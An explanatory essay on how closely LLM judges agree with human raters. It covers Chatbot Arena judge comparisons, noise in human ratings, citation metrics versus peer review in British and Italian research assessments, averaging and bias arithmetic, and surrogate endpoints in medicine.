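AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because the human raters in its data, like the LLM judge, preferred longer answers. The correction could therefore remove part of what people really want. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction, which suggests that the correction mostly removes the judge's excess preference for length, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

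LLM judges also respond to style, such as whether an answer contains a list. A similar regression can correct for any feature, but only if researchers think to measure it.

The answers being graded can mislead an LLM judge. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Zheng and colleagues cut this to three by having GPT-4 solve each problem first and including its solution in the grading prompt. These failure rates are for a 2023 model, but giving the judge a reference solution is still a common precaution.

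### What happens when the judge changes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether the early optimism about LLM judges holds for newer systems and judges. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons from 2025, covering 33 pairings of nine AI systems. Five LLM judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google evaluated every comparison twice, once with the two answers in each order, at a total cost of about $157.

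Han and Kim wrote down their predictions before collecting the judges' verdicts. They expected the judges to disagree with many single votes but to rank the nine systems much as the voters did, which is what earlier research had suggested. Specifically, they predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was below 0.6 as predicted, at 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), but the median tau was only 0.67, ranging from 0.17 to 0.89 across judges.

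| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Clear winners named (of 23 pairs) | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

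Nine systems form 36 pairs. The rankings from Haiku and Flash-Lite each had two of those pairs in the opposite order from the voters' ranking, those from Opus and Sonnet each had six, and Luna's had 15. A developer who chose Luna would therefore have gotten a ranking almost unrelated to the voters'.

The kappas understate how well the single verdicts matched the voters' choices, because they count every tie as a disagreement. Han and Kim kept only comparisons in which the voter had picked a winner, but the judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of them. If voters chose the left and right answers about equally often, the kappas imply that Flash-Lite picked the voter's choice in roughly 70% of the comparisons where it named a winner, Opus in 63% and Luna in 54%. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of Chatbot Arena votes on the same basis. The systems compared in 2023 differed much more in quality, which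 probably explains a good part of the drop.

Opus and Sonnet, the larger and more capable models, agreed with the voters less than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they can't test this with their data. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

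People without human ratings often check one judge against another from a different company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges on the 23 pairs of systems for which the votes showed a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each judged 22 pairs correctly and got the same one wrong, so comparing them revealed no errors. Luna named a clear winner for 14 pairs and was correct on half of them. When Luna agreed with one of the other two, the verdict was correct for seven of eight pairs, but this left the other 15 pairs without a verdict.

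On average, when two judges reached the same conclusion, it matched the voters' 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single judge. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Someone without human votes would see only that the two judges agreed, and could not tell whether the second had caught any of the first one's errors or repeated them.

Larger panels do not solve this. A majority vote of all five judges ranked the systems less accurately than either Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges predicted human preferences less well than one small model that the researchers had trained on such preferences.

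Collecting more verdicts from the same judge makes its average more precise but doesn't move it towards the voters' view, so it helps only if the judge already tends to favour the same systems as the voters. Han and Kim resampled the data for the 23 pairs of systems in which voters preferred one side by at least 60% to 40%. For 22 of these, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time, while reaching the same accuracy with human votes took 50 or more for eight pairs. A good judge is thus less noisy than individual voters. But Opus never reached 95% for eight pairs, nor Luna for 16, even with the largest samples available.

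The study's main limitation is that each comparison has only one vote. When all three cheap judges named a winner, all three contradicted the voter in 15.8% of comparisons, but this would have happened in only 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen an answer that most people would consider worse. The same ambiguity arises in a study by Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena. Han and Kim report that when all twelve of its judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

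Noisy votes can't explain as much of the disagreement over the ranking, because each pair of systems has about 120 votes and differences between individual voters largely average out. Some of the judges' preferences were clearly systematic. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. Still, there were only nine systems, and randomly placed errors could have produced a tau like the one observed for each judge. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Their finding that rankings depend on the judge holds without Luna, since the other four judges have a median tau of 0.78, but the large benefit they found from adding a second judge depends on Luna alone.

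### Agreement on narrower questions

LLM judges agree much more closely with people when they have something definite to check. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave AI systems 118 problems that involve finding a formula to fit scientific data. LLM judges checked formulas against a list of requirements from the scientific literature, such as whether a quantity stays above zero. They also graded, on five levels, how much of a hidden formula a system had recovered, and decided whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matched the published one.

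Huang and colleagues' check on the judges is a good example of the procedure. For each task, they drew 15 outputs from each of nine AI systems, 135 in all, spread evenly over the judge's high and low scores. Five researchers with scientific training labelled every output without seeing the system's name or the judge's label. Huang and colleagues then compared the judge's labels with the experts' majority label, and the experts' labels with one another.

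The table gives kappas for these tasks and for two others in which the judge had an explicit standard to apply.

| Task | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Check a formula against requirements (Huang and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Grade the recovery of a hidden formula (Huang and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Match a formula to the published one (Huang and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
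| Compare an answer with a reference answer (Han, Titericz and colleagues; best judge) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spot a specific kind of undesirable behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Huang and colleagues compared the judges with the majority of five experts, which slightly raises the measured agreement because a majority is less noisy than any one expert. But the judges also agreed well with each expert individually, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88. The kappa for the hidden formulas gives partial credit for near misses. The judge and the experts chose the same level for only 67% of these formulas but were within one level of each other for 98.5%.

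In the NVIDIA study, three experts and 54 LLM judges rated whether answers to 1,994 questions matched the reference answers fully, partly or not at all. Half of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. The judges included some of NVIDIA's own models, such as Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super, which had a kappa of 0.775 with the experts, compared with 0.801 between experts. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which has to compare whole pieces of professional work, agreed less closely with its experts.

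*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, used a smaller check, in which six people labelled 90 responses between them. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI systems to talk to people with dementia, reports an intermediate result. Its LLM judge compared pairs of conversations, a more subjective task, and its verdicts had a kappa of 0.64 with the majority view of three raters on 400 pairs.

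A checklist or reference answer probably helps because the judge no longer has to infer what people value, but it does not guarantee agreement. In the human-rights study by Raina and colleagues, the judges could compare each legal analysis with the court's own reasoning, yet their scores for thoroughness still correlated only weakly with the students' average. People have more room to disagree about how thorough an analysis is than about whether a formula ever goes below zero.

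The students disagreed less than their alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their scores for thoroughness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, although much of that agreement is chance because the scores were bunched near the top of the scale. The LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did on thoroughness, with an alpha of 0.41, but their alpha for conciseness was only 0.08, about the same as the students' 0.11.

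The judges would have served well enough for ranking the three prompts that Raina and colleagues used to produce the analyses. The students gave the highest average score for thoroughness to a prompt with a legal expert's step-by-step instructions (4.45), followed by one based on the court's official guide (4.22) and one with no legal guidance (3.95). The judges' averages were lower but in the same order (4.13, 4.00 and 3.61). With only three prompts, this could be luck, since two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. But the judges would have been a poor guide to what needed fixing. For two of the prompts, they found the analysis weakest on whether a restriction on speech had a legitimate aim, while the students found it weakest on whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

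### How reliable are the human ratings?

Noise in human ratings limits how high any judge's agreement rate can be. Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with a single rater only 70% of the time, which is about how often Flash-Lite agreed with the Chatbot Arena voters. It would agree with the majority of three raters 78% of the time and of five raters 84% of the time. The same judge gets a higher agreement rate because the majority vote becomes more accurate as raters are added.

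People disagree more about some outputs than others. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven people compare 23 pairs of answers, nearly all chosen because LLM judges had disagreed about them. Agreement on which answer was better ranged from 40% to 100% across the pairs, so people can agree about a pair even when LLM judges don't.

A vote can also mean something other than "this answer is better". Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions, so they know what they want from an answer, while a judge must infer this from the question's wording. In the data that Han and Kim used, described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, voters could also declare a tie or reject both answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions the usual assumption that a draw means the two systems are equally good. Voters may also miss factual errors. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard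 that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to the same or very similar material. In one dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, a person rated the harmfulness of a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, but rated a reworded version at 0.

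These inconsistencies can change a dataset's results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the second dataset, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

That does not prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severity may partly explain consistency. But a judge that matched the original majority would disagree with the filtered majority on almost a fifth of the requests, so its measured quality would depend on which raters were kept.

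The human evaluators' expertise can matter even more. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with three experts and five crowd workers who had all rated 1,600 summaries of news articles. It estimated the quality of each summary with a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict raters are and how hard it is to earn high scores on each criterion. For seven of the larger judges, the correlation between the judges' and the humans' estimates was 0.41 when all eight people were included and 0.69 when only the experts were, although the judges' ratings were the same. A developer who relied on the pooled human ratings might have rejected judges that matched the experts fairly well.

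Cong and colleagues also tested whether the same cases were hard for people and judges. They called a case hard if its ratings differed a lot from what a statistical model predicted based on the summary's quality and the raters' strictness. Across all 17 judges, the cases that were hard for judges had almost no relation to those that were hard for people (rho = 0.09). Rating whether a summary was faithful to the article was hard more often for judges (75% of cases) than for people (51%), while rating coherence was hard less often for judges (35%) than for people (57%). All the judges were fairly small open models, so different cases may be hard for the best current judges. But if the pattern holds, disagreement among human raters is a poor guide to which of a judge's scores to double-check.

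## Choosing the level and the standard by which agreement is judged

The LLM judges that Han and Kim tested agreed poorly with individual votes (median kappa 0.22) but better with the voters' ranking of nine systems (median tau 0.67). Anyone deciding whether a judge can replace people has to choose which kind of agreement matters and how much is enough. Research assessment specialists have argued over both questions for years, because grading universities by citations would cost less than having experts read tens of thousands of publications.

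### Single articles and whole universities

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of experts grade publications that British universities submit, and the results affect the universities' funding and reputations. *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 report for England's university funding council, compared citation metrics with the panels' grades for individual articles in the 2014 exercise. The correlations were about 0.2 to 0.4, and this low agreement was one of the report's arguments for keeping expert judgement.

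Most earlier studies of British research assessments had found correlations of about 0.7 between metrics and peer review. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, note that these studies compared results for whole departments or universities. They argue that this is the right level for the REF, which is meant to assess institutions' research. A metric that is wrong about many articles could still rank institutions correctly if its errors cancel out. They accept that the low correlations found for individual articles count against using metrics at that level.

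Traag and Waltman calculated what share of each university's submissions in a field were among the 10% most cited publications of their kind, and compared it with the share that received four stars. The correlation was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health. It was only 0.39 in mathematical sciences and 0.10 in anthropology and development studies. In the humanities the metric was based on little data because the citation database covered few of the submissions, only 9% in classics, for example.

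Even at the same level, agreement depends on which publications are compared. An institution-level analysis by the publisher Elsevier found a correlation of about 0.3 in physics, while Traag and Waltman found 0.86. They think the most likely reason is that Elsevier counted everything a university had published, while they counted only what it had submitted.

Agreement on single articles also varies greatly by field. In *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) compared the provisional grades of 87,739 articles in the 2021 exercise with citation counts adjusted for field and year. Spearman's rho ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across 34 fields. It was highest in medicine, biology, physics and chemistry, and lowest in the arts and humanities, with engineering and the social sciences mostly in between. In every field, at least one of the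 25 most cited articles had a grade below the top one, four stars.

In chemistry, the correlation was 0.57 for single articles and 0.83 for institutions, which fits the idea that errors cancel out. In mathematical sciences, it was 0.35 for articles and 0.39 for institutions. The comparison is rough because the article and institution figures come from different exercises and use different citation metrics. But universities submitted an average of 132 mathematical sciences publications, and averaging over that many should remove most random error. Either mathematics departments differ little in quality, or citations consistently undervalue some departments and overvalue others.

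### What averaging removes

A simple calculation shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose people and an LLM judge each score outputs from many AI systems, and each score is the system's true quality plus a random error unrelated to the other's. True quality has a variance of 0.05 between systems, and the error on each side has a variance of 0.95. The correlation between the two scores for single outputs is the shared variance divided by the total variance, or 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05.

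Averaging scores over 100 outputs per system divides the error variance by 100, to 0.0095. The correlation between the average scores is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 0.84, so a judge that is almost useless for scoring a single answer can still rank systems well.

Suppose the judge also has a bias that differs by system, perhaps because it rates the writing style of some systems higher than people do. If this bias has a variance of 0.05 and is unrelated to quality, the judge's averages have a variance of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.1095, while the people's averages still have a variance of 0.0595. The correlation falls to 0.05/√(0.1095 × 0.0595), or about 0.62. Averaging over more outputs does not remove the bias, so the correlation can never exceed 0.05/√(0.10 × 0.05), or about 0.71.

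| Outputs per system | Correlation without bias | Correlation with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the bias makes almost no difference. A developer therefore cannot learn from a study of single outputs whether the judge will rank systems well, and has to check the ranking directly. Similarly, a high correlation between system averages is no evidence of agreement on single answers, which a company needs if it uses a judge to block harmful answers before customers see them.

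Thelwall and colleagues similarly warn that weak correlations for single articles can become strong ones for large departments only if citations are not biased against a type of research, such as qualitative work in a field that also uses other methods. A department that specialises in such work would get too low a score however many articles it submitted.

### Agreement that comes from size

Funding depends on a university's total output of good research as well as on its average quality. Citation metrics correlate much more strongly with reviewers' ratings when totals are compared instead of averages, but size alone can cause this. Suppose reviewers give four stars to 20% of the papers from a university with 1,000 papers and to 40% from a university with 50, while 40% of the large university's papers and 20% of the small one's are highly cited. The two measures disagree about which university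 has the higher average quality, but the large university leads on both totals, by 200 to 20 on four-star papers and by 400 to 10 on highly cited ones, so the measures seem to agree.

Traag and Waltman demonstrated the effect with a simulation. They drew two unrelated random numbers for each of 1,000 imaginary institutions, to represent quality according to reviewers and according to citations. They then multiplied both numbers by the institution's size, drawn from a distribution with a few very large values. The resulting totals could still have a correlation as high as 0.7 to 0.8. In the real data for mathematical sciences, the correlation was 0.39 between shares and 0.96 between totals.

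The same thing would happen on an AI leaderboard if some systems took part in far more comparisons than others and someone correlated each system's win count from the LLM judge with its win count from human evaluators. Using win rates instead of counts avoids the problem.

### Measuring the size of the differences

Even a correlation between shares doesn't show how much a university's result would change. Traag and Waltman therefore measured the change directly. In physics, reviewers awarded about 0.49 four-star grades for every highly cited publication. If half of a department's publications are highly cited, the metric predicts that 24.5% will have four stars. If reviewers gave four stars to 27%, the difference is 2.5 percentage points. The median absolute difference is the middle value of these differences, ignoring sign, across the departments in a field. For totals, Traag and Waltman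 express each difference as a percentage of the number of four-star publications.

| Field | Correlation of shares | Correlation of totals | Median difference in share (percentage points) | Median difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.89 | 0.95 | 5.9 | 27% |
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Biological sciences | 0.69 | 0.98 | 9.0 | 32% |
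| Mechanical and related engineering | 0.39 | 0.98 | 4.1 | 30% |
| Mathematical sciences | 0.39 | 0.96 | 5.9 | 33% |

Economics has the highest correlation between shares, but its median difference is twice that of physics and larger than that of mechanical engineering. This is probably because economics departments differ more from one another, so even fairly large errors leave most of them in the right order. A university that cares about its place in a ranking might look at the correlation, while one that wants to know how its grades would change needs the difference.

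Half of all departments differ by more than the median, sometimes by much more. In physics, a switch to citations would have cut Oxford's four-star publications by 22% and more than tripled Aberystwyth's. Similarly, an LLM judge whose win rates are typically within three percentage points of people's could still be badly wrong about one system, so a developer would want to know the largest difference as well as the median.

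### How much would a second panel differ?

Whether three percentage points is a small difference depends on how much the result would change if a second panel of experts graded the same publications. Traag and Waltman had no data on disagreement between REF reviewers, so they modelled it. In their model, every publication has a true value that nobody can observe. Reviewers perceive that value multiplied by a random error, and award four stars if the perceived value is above a threshold. The model draws plausible true values for the publications based on their real grades, then applies new random errors to simulate a second panel. Traag and Waltman ran this simulation 1,000 times each for a low and a high level of error.

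In physics, the citation metric differed from the real panel's results by 2.8 percentage points. The simulated second panels typically came closer, by a little over one point when error was low and by less than one point when it was high. Traag and Waltman conclude that citations agree with reviewers in physics, clinical medicine and public health about as well as reviewers might agree with one another, and that these fields could consider switching to citation metrics if agreement were the only concern.

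That conclusion depends on levels of error that Traag and Waltman chose. The model also assumes that reviewers' errors on different publications are unrelated. If one panel valued theoretical physics more highly than another did, its errors would not cancel out within a department that specialised in theory, and real panels would differ more than simulated ones. In some fields, reviewers could also see citation data, which may have brought their grades closer to the metric.

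Developers of LLM judges are better placed, because they can measure how much human ratings disagree with each other. They can split the ratings into two random halves, rank the systems with each, and see whether the judge's ranking differs from the human rankings by more than those differ from each other. Each half is noisier than the full set of ratings, so this somewhat overstates the human disagreement.

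### The Italian experiment

Italy did collect separate grades from pairs of reviewers. Its first national assessment relied on peer review alone. *The first Italian research assessment exercise* (Franceschet, 2009) used the results to test citation metrics, and recommended combining metrics with expert review in future. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the published version of the study found correlations of 0.8 in physics and 0.6 in chemistry between institutions' averages.

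For its next assessment, covering 2004 to 2010, the Italian evaluation agency ANVUR graded most science articles automatically, using their citations and their journal's impact factor. If the two indicators conflicted, it sent the article to reviewers. It then combined both kinds of grade in each department's score. A department's score could therefore depend on how many of its articles went to reviewers, unless the two methods gave similar grades.

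To test this, ANVUR had reviewers also grade a random sample of 9,199 articles, about a tenth of those submitted. Each method put articles into one of four classes, from "excellent" to "limited". Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.34 overall. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 in nine areas of science and engineering, and was 0.54 in economics and statistics. The agency described the agreement as "more than adequate", and the economists who reported on their own area called the two methods "close substitutes".

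Baccini and De Nicolao (2015), in *Do they agree?*, replied that agreement was poor. They compared the results with five published guidelines for interpreting kappa. A kappa of 0.34 is "fair" under two of them, "poor" under one and "unacceptable" under the other two. The guidelines undermine the agency's description, since 0.34 is not good under any of them. But they contradict each other, and none accounts for what happens to a department when its articles get the wrong grades.

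Baccini and De Nicolao also argued that the high figure for economics and statistics came from a different procedure. Reviewers in that area could look up the class of an article's journal, which alone determined the automatic grade. If two reviewers disagreed, members of the area's panel, which had drawn up the journal ranking, decided the final grade. This happened for at least 326 of the 590 articles.

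A second experiment supports this criticism. For articles from 2011 to 2014, economics and statistics followed the same procedure as the other areas, and their kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.31 (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2018, *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*). Overall kappa also fell, from 0.34 to 0.26, so the change in procedure may not explain the whole drop in economics and statistics.

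Comparing the metric with human reviewers supports the agency's case better than the adjectives it chose to describe agreement. In the first experiment, two reviewers agreed with each other less (0.28) than the automatic grade agreed with the final peer-review grade (0.34). Baccini and colleagues object that the agency had left out 1,602 articles whose citations and impact factor conflicted, and that reviewers also agreed less on these. Counting those articles as failures of the metric lowers its agreement with peer review to 0.23, compared with 0.27 between reviewers on the whole sample. Counting them as failures seems harsh, because the real assessment sent those articles to reviewers.

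A more serious problem is that the final peer-review grade drew on two reviewers, which makes it less noisy than one reviewer's grade. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and two reviewers agree at 0.28, a third reviewer would agree with the average of the first two at 0.28/√0.64, or 0.35. The automatic grades agreed with the final grade almost exactly that well. So citations were about as good a guide to the final grade as a third reviewer would have been, whereas the agency's comparison suggested they were better than a reviewer. Even this may overstate how good a guide they were, because the reviewers had seen the citation data.

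Even if the automatic method agreed with a reviewer as well as another reviewer does, it would not be safe to mix the two methods. Of the 590 articles in economics and statistics, the automatic method graded 198 as excellent, while peer review graded only 116 that way. The average scores were nearly equal, at 0.56 and 0.54 on the official scale from 0 to 1, so mixing the methods would distort a count of excellent articles far more than an average. Baccini and colleagues accept that errors may cancel out if both kinds of grade are spread evenly across departments, but departments differ in how much of their work goes to reviewers.

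This is a risk for AI leaderboards. Suppose a developer has human ratings for last year's systems and uses an LLM judge to score this year's. If the judge gives higher scores than people would, the new systems will look better than they are relative to the old ones, even if the judge ranks the new systems perfectly among themselves.

### An LLM judge at both levels

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports how well LLM judges agreed with people on single outputs and on whole models. The 25 models answered 20 everyday requests five times each, giving 2,500 outputs. Each of three LLM judges scored all the outputs except those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the outputs. The ratings covered five traits rather than overall quality: guardedness (caution and refusals), responsiveness (adapting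 to the user), boldness (originality and confidence), verbosity (unrequested additions such as disclaimers) and deference (sticking to the request and withholding judgment).

The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on numerical ratings, for single outputs and the ordinary correlation for the models' averages.

| Trait | Single outputs | Models, same 300 outputs | Models, judges' scores for all 2,500 outputs |
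|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The judges would be poor at identifying the boldest answers but moderately good at identifying the boldest models. Averaging helped much less for verbosity. Looking only at single outputs would make the judges seem far better at assessing verbosity than boldness, although they ranked the models about equally well on both.

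Most of the correlations are higher when the judges' averages come from the same 300 outputs that people rated. If one of a model's few sampled outputs is unusually cautious, it will shift both the people's and the judges' ratings, which raises their agreement without showing more about how the model usually behaves. Contreras also picked the 300 outputs to include low, middling and high scores from the judges, and warns that this wide range raises agreement.

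### Close competitors

Wide differences between the things compared raise a correlation, as they did in the entity alignment study. When the things compared are all similar, the correlation is lower, an effect known as range restriction. For example, universities submit their best work to the REF, and about 84% of the articles in the data that Thelwall and colleagues received had one of the top two grades. Citations would probably correlate more strongly with quality if the data covered everything researchers publish.

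Suppose the systems in the worked example were half as far apart in quality, which would cut the variance between them from 0.05 to 0.0125. With 100 outputs per system and no bias, the correlation would fall from 0.84 to 0.57, although the judge and the people would be as accurate as before. Scoring four times as many outputs per system would bring the correlation back to 0.84.

A biased judge does much worse. If its bias stays the same size while the systems become more alike, the correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.31, and the highest value it can reach with unlimited outputs falls from 0.71 to 0.45. There is no general reason for the bias to shrink with the differences in quality, because two systems of nearly equal quality can still have very different styles.

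A correlation from a leaderboard that runs from weak models to the best ones therefore overstates how well the judge agrees with human raters when the systems are close in quality. A developer comparing such systems will also need more human ratings for each one to check the judge.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in human ratings also lowers the correlation. When both measures are noisy, the standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This correction made little difference to the AI journal survey. In the example with 100 outputs per system and a biased judge, the people's averages have a reliability of 0.05/0.0595, or 0.84. The judge's averages have a reliability of 0.10/0.1095, or 0.91, because its bias is consistent and so counts as reliable. The corrected correlation is 0.62/√(0.84 × 0.91), or about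 0.71, which still includes the effect of the bias because the correction removes only random error.

The corrected figure estimates how well the judge would match people if both scored unlimited outputs. It is useful for deciding whether to collect more ratings or find a better judge, but it overstates how well the judge's current scores match the current ratings.

In the study of 25 models, the reliability of people's average ratings was 0.62 for guardedness, 0.50 for boldness, 0.47 for responsiveness, and 0.31 for both verbosity and deference. Each model's average came from only about 12 outputs. If the judges' averages over all 2,500 outputs contain almost no noise, correcting for noise in people's ratings raises the correlation between judges and people from 0.53 to 0.95 for verbosity and from 0.63 to 0.80 for guardedness. For deference it rises only from 0.25 to 0.45, so noise alone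 probably doesn't explain that disagreement. These estimates are very imprecise. The uncorrected correlation for verbosity has a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.82, and the uncertainty in the reliabilities adds further error.

The correction also affects the study's comparison of verbosity ratings. Contreras found that the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with the models' average word counts at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, and took this as evidence that judges rely too heavily on length. Correcting for noise in the human ratings raises the 0.44 to about 0.79, so most of the gap may come from having too few human ratings.

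Correcting for noise closes less of another gap. Contreras had the models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. The judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated with these descriptions at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings, and the correction raises the human figure only to about 0.26. The judges and the models they score may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, a bias that averaging could not remove. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the original correlations is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and Contreras tested five traits.

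## Testing whether a higher score means a better result

Developers often use an LLM judge to find out whether a change, such as a rewritten prompt or a new model, has improved their system. A study showing that existing systems with higher scores also tend to get higher human ratings can't establish this, because a particular change could still raise the score and lower the ratings. Human ratings are also an imperfect guide to quality, which weakens the inference from score to quality even for existing systems.

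### How much two correlations guarantee

Suppose a citation metric correlates with an expert survey at r, and the survey correlates with the true quality of journals at s. It is tempting to conclude that the metric must correlate fairly well with quality. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves that the metric's correlation with quality can lie anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

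The proof splits the metric into a part that the survey predicts and a remainder unrelated to the survey, and does the same for quality. The two predictable parts contribute rs to the correlation between the metric and quality. The rest depends on the correlation between the two remainders, which could be anything from −1 to 1. The survey provides no information about how the remainders correlate, because both are by construction unrelated to the survey.

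If r is 0.8 and s is 0.7 (an invented value), rs is 0.56 and the square root is √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.43, so the metric's correlation with quality is between 0.13 and 0.99. The table gives this range and the ranges for two correlations from earlier studies: 0.623 between citations and the survey of AI journals, and 0.98 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. The formula works for Spearman's rho because rho is an ordinary correlation between ranks.

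| Surrogate with reference measure (r) | Reference measure with quality (s) | Lowest possible | rs | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.623 | 0.7 | −0.12 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the citation score could have no relation to quality, or even a slightly negative one. Wiseman and Sørensen (2017), in *Bounds with Imperfect Instruments*, cite a proof that if two correlations, r and s, are positive and r² + s² is greater than 1, the third correlation must also be positive. With an r of 0.623, the survey would have to correlate with quality at more than 0.78 to guarantee a positive correlation between the citation score and quality.

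The lowest values are unlikely. If nothing else is known about the three measures, the best guess is rs. The bottom of the range is possible only if the part of citations that the survey doesn't capture is the exact opposite of the part of quality that it doesn't capture. A partial conflict is easy to imagine. For example, careful checking of manuscripts might improve a journal but leave it with a lower h-index, because it publishes fewer articles that can be cited. The survey wouldn't reflect the improvement if the researchers surveyed didn't notice the checking.

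Even a perfect correlation between score and quality would describe only the systems that exist now. If better AI systems happen to write longer answers, length correlates with quality, but telling a weak system to write more won't make it good.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. It can take years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

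One surrogate for death from heart disease was ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Patients who had more of it were more likely to die, and several drugs suppressed it. US regulators approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In the trial, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour were randomly assigned to flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but an interim analysis in 1989 found that more patients were dying on them than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped giving them. In 1992 they stopped a follow-up trial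 of a third drug because of higher mortality.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates in 1989. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, quotes his definition, under which a test for no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. In practice, the main requirement is that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. Once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs failed this requirement. If they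 had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, fewer patients would have died.

Few surrogates can meet Prentice's strict criteria, which *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Passing the statistical test also doesn't prove that a surrogate is valid, because something unmeasured may affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

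The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three routes to the paradox in 2013. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI evaluation:

- The treatment harms patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart drugs did by triggering fatal arrhythmias. Similarly, a new prompt might improve a chatbot's answers but make it so slow that users leave. A judge that reads only the answers would miss this.
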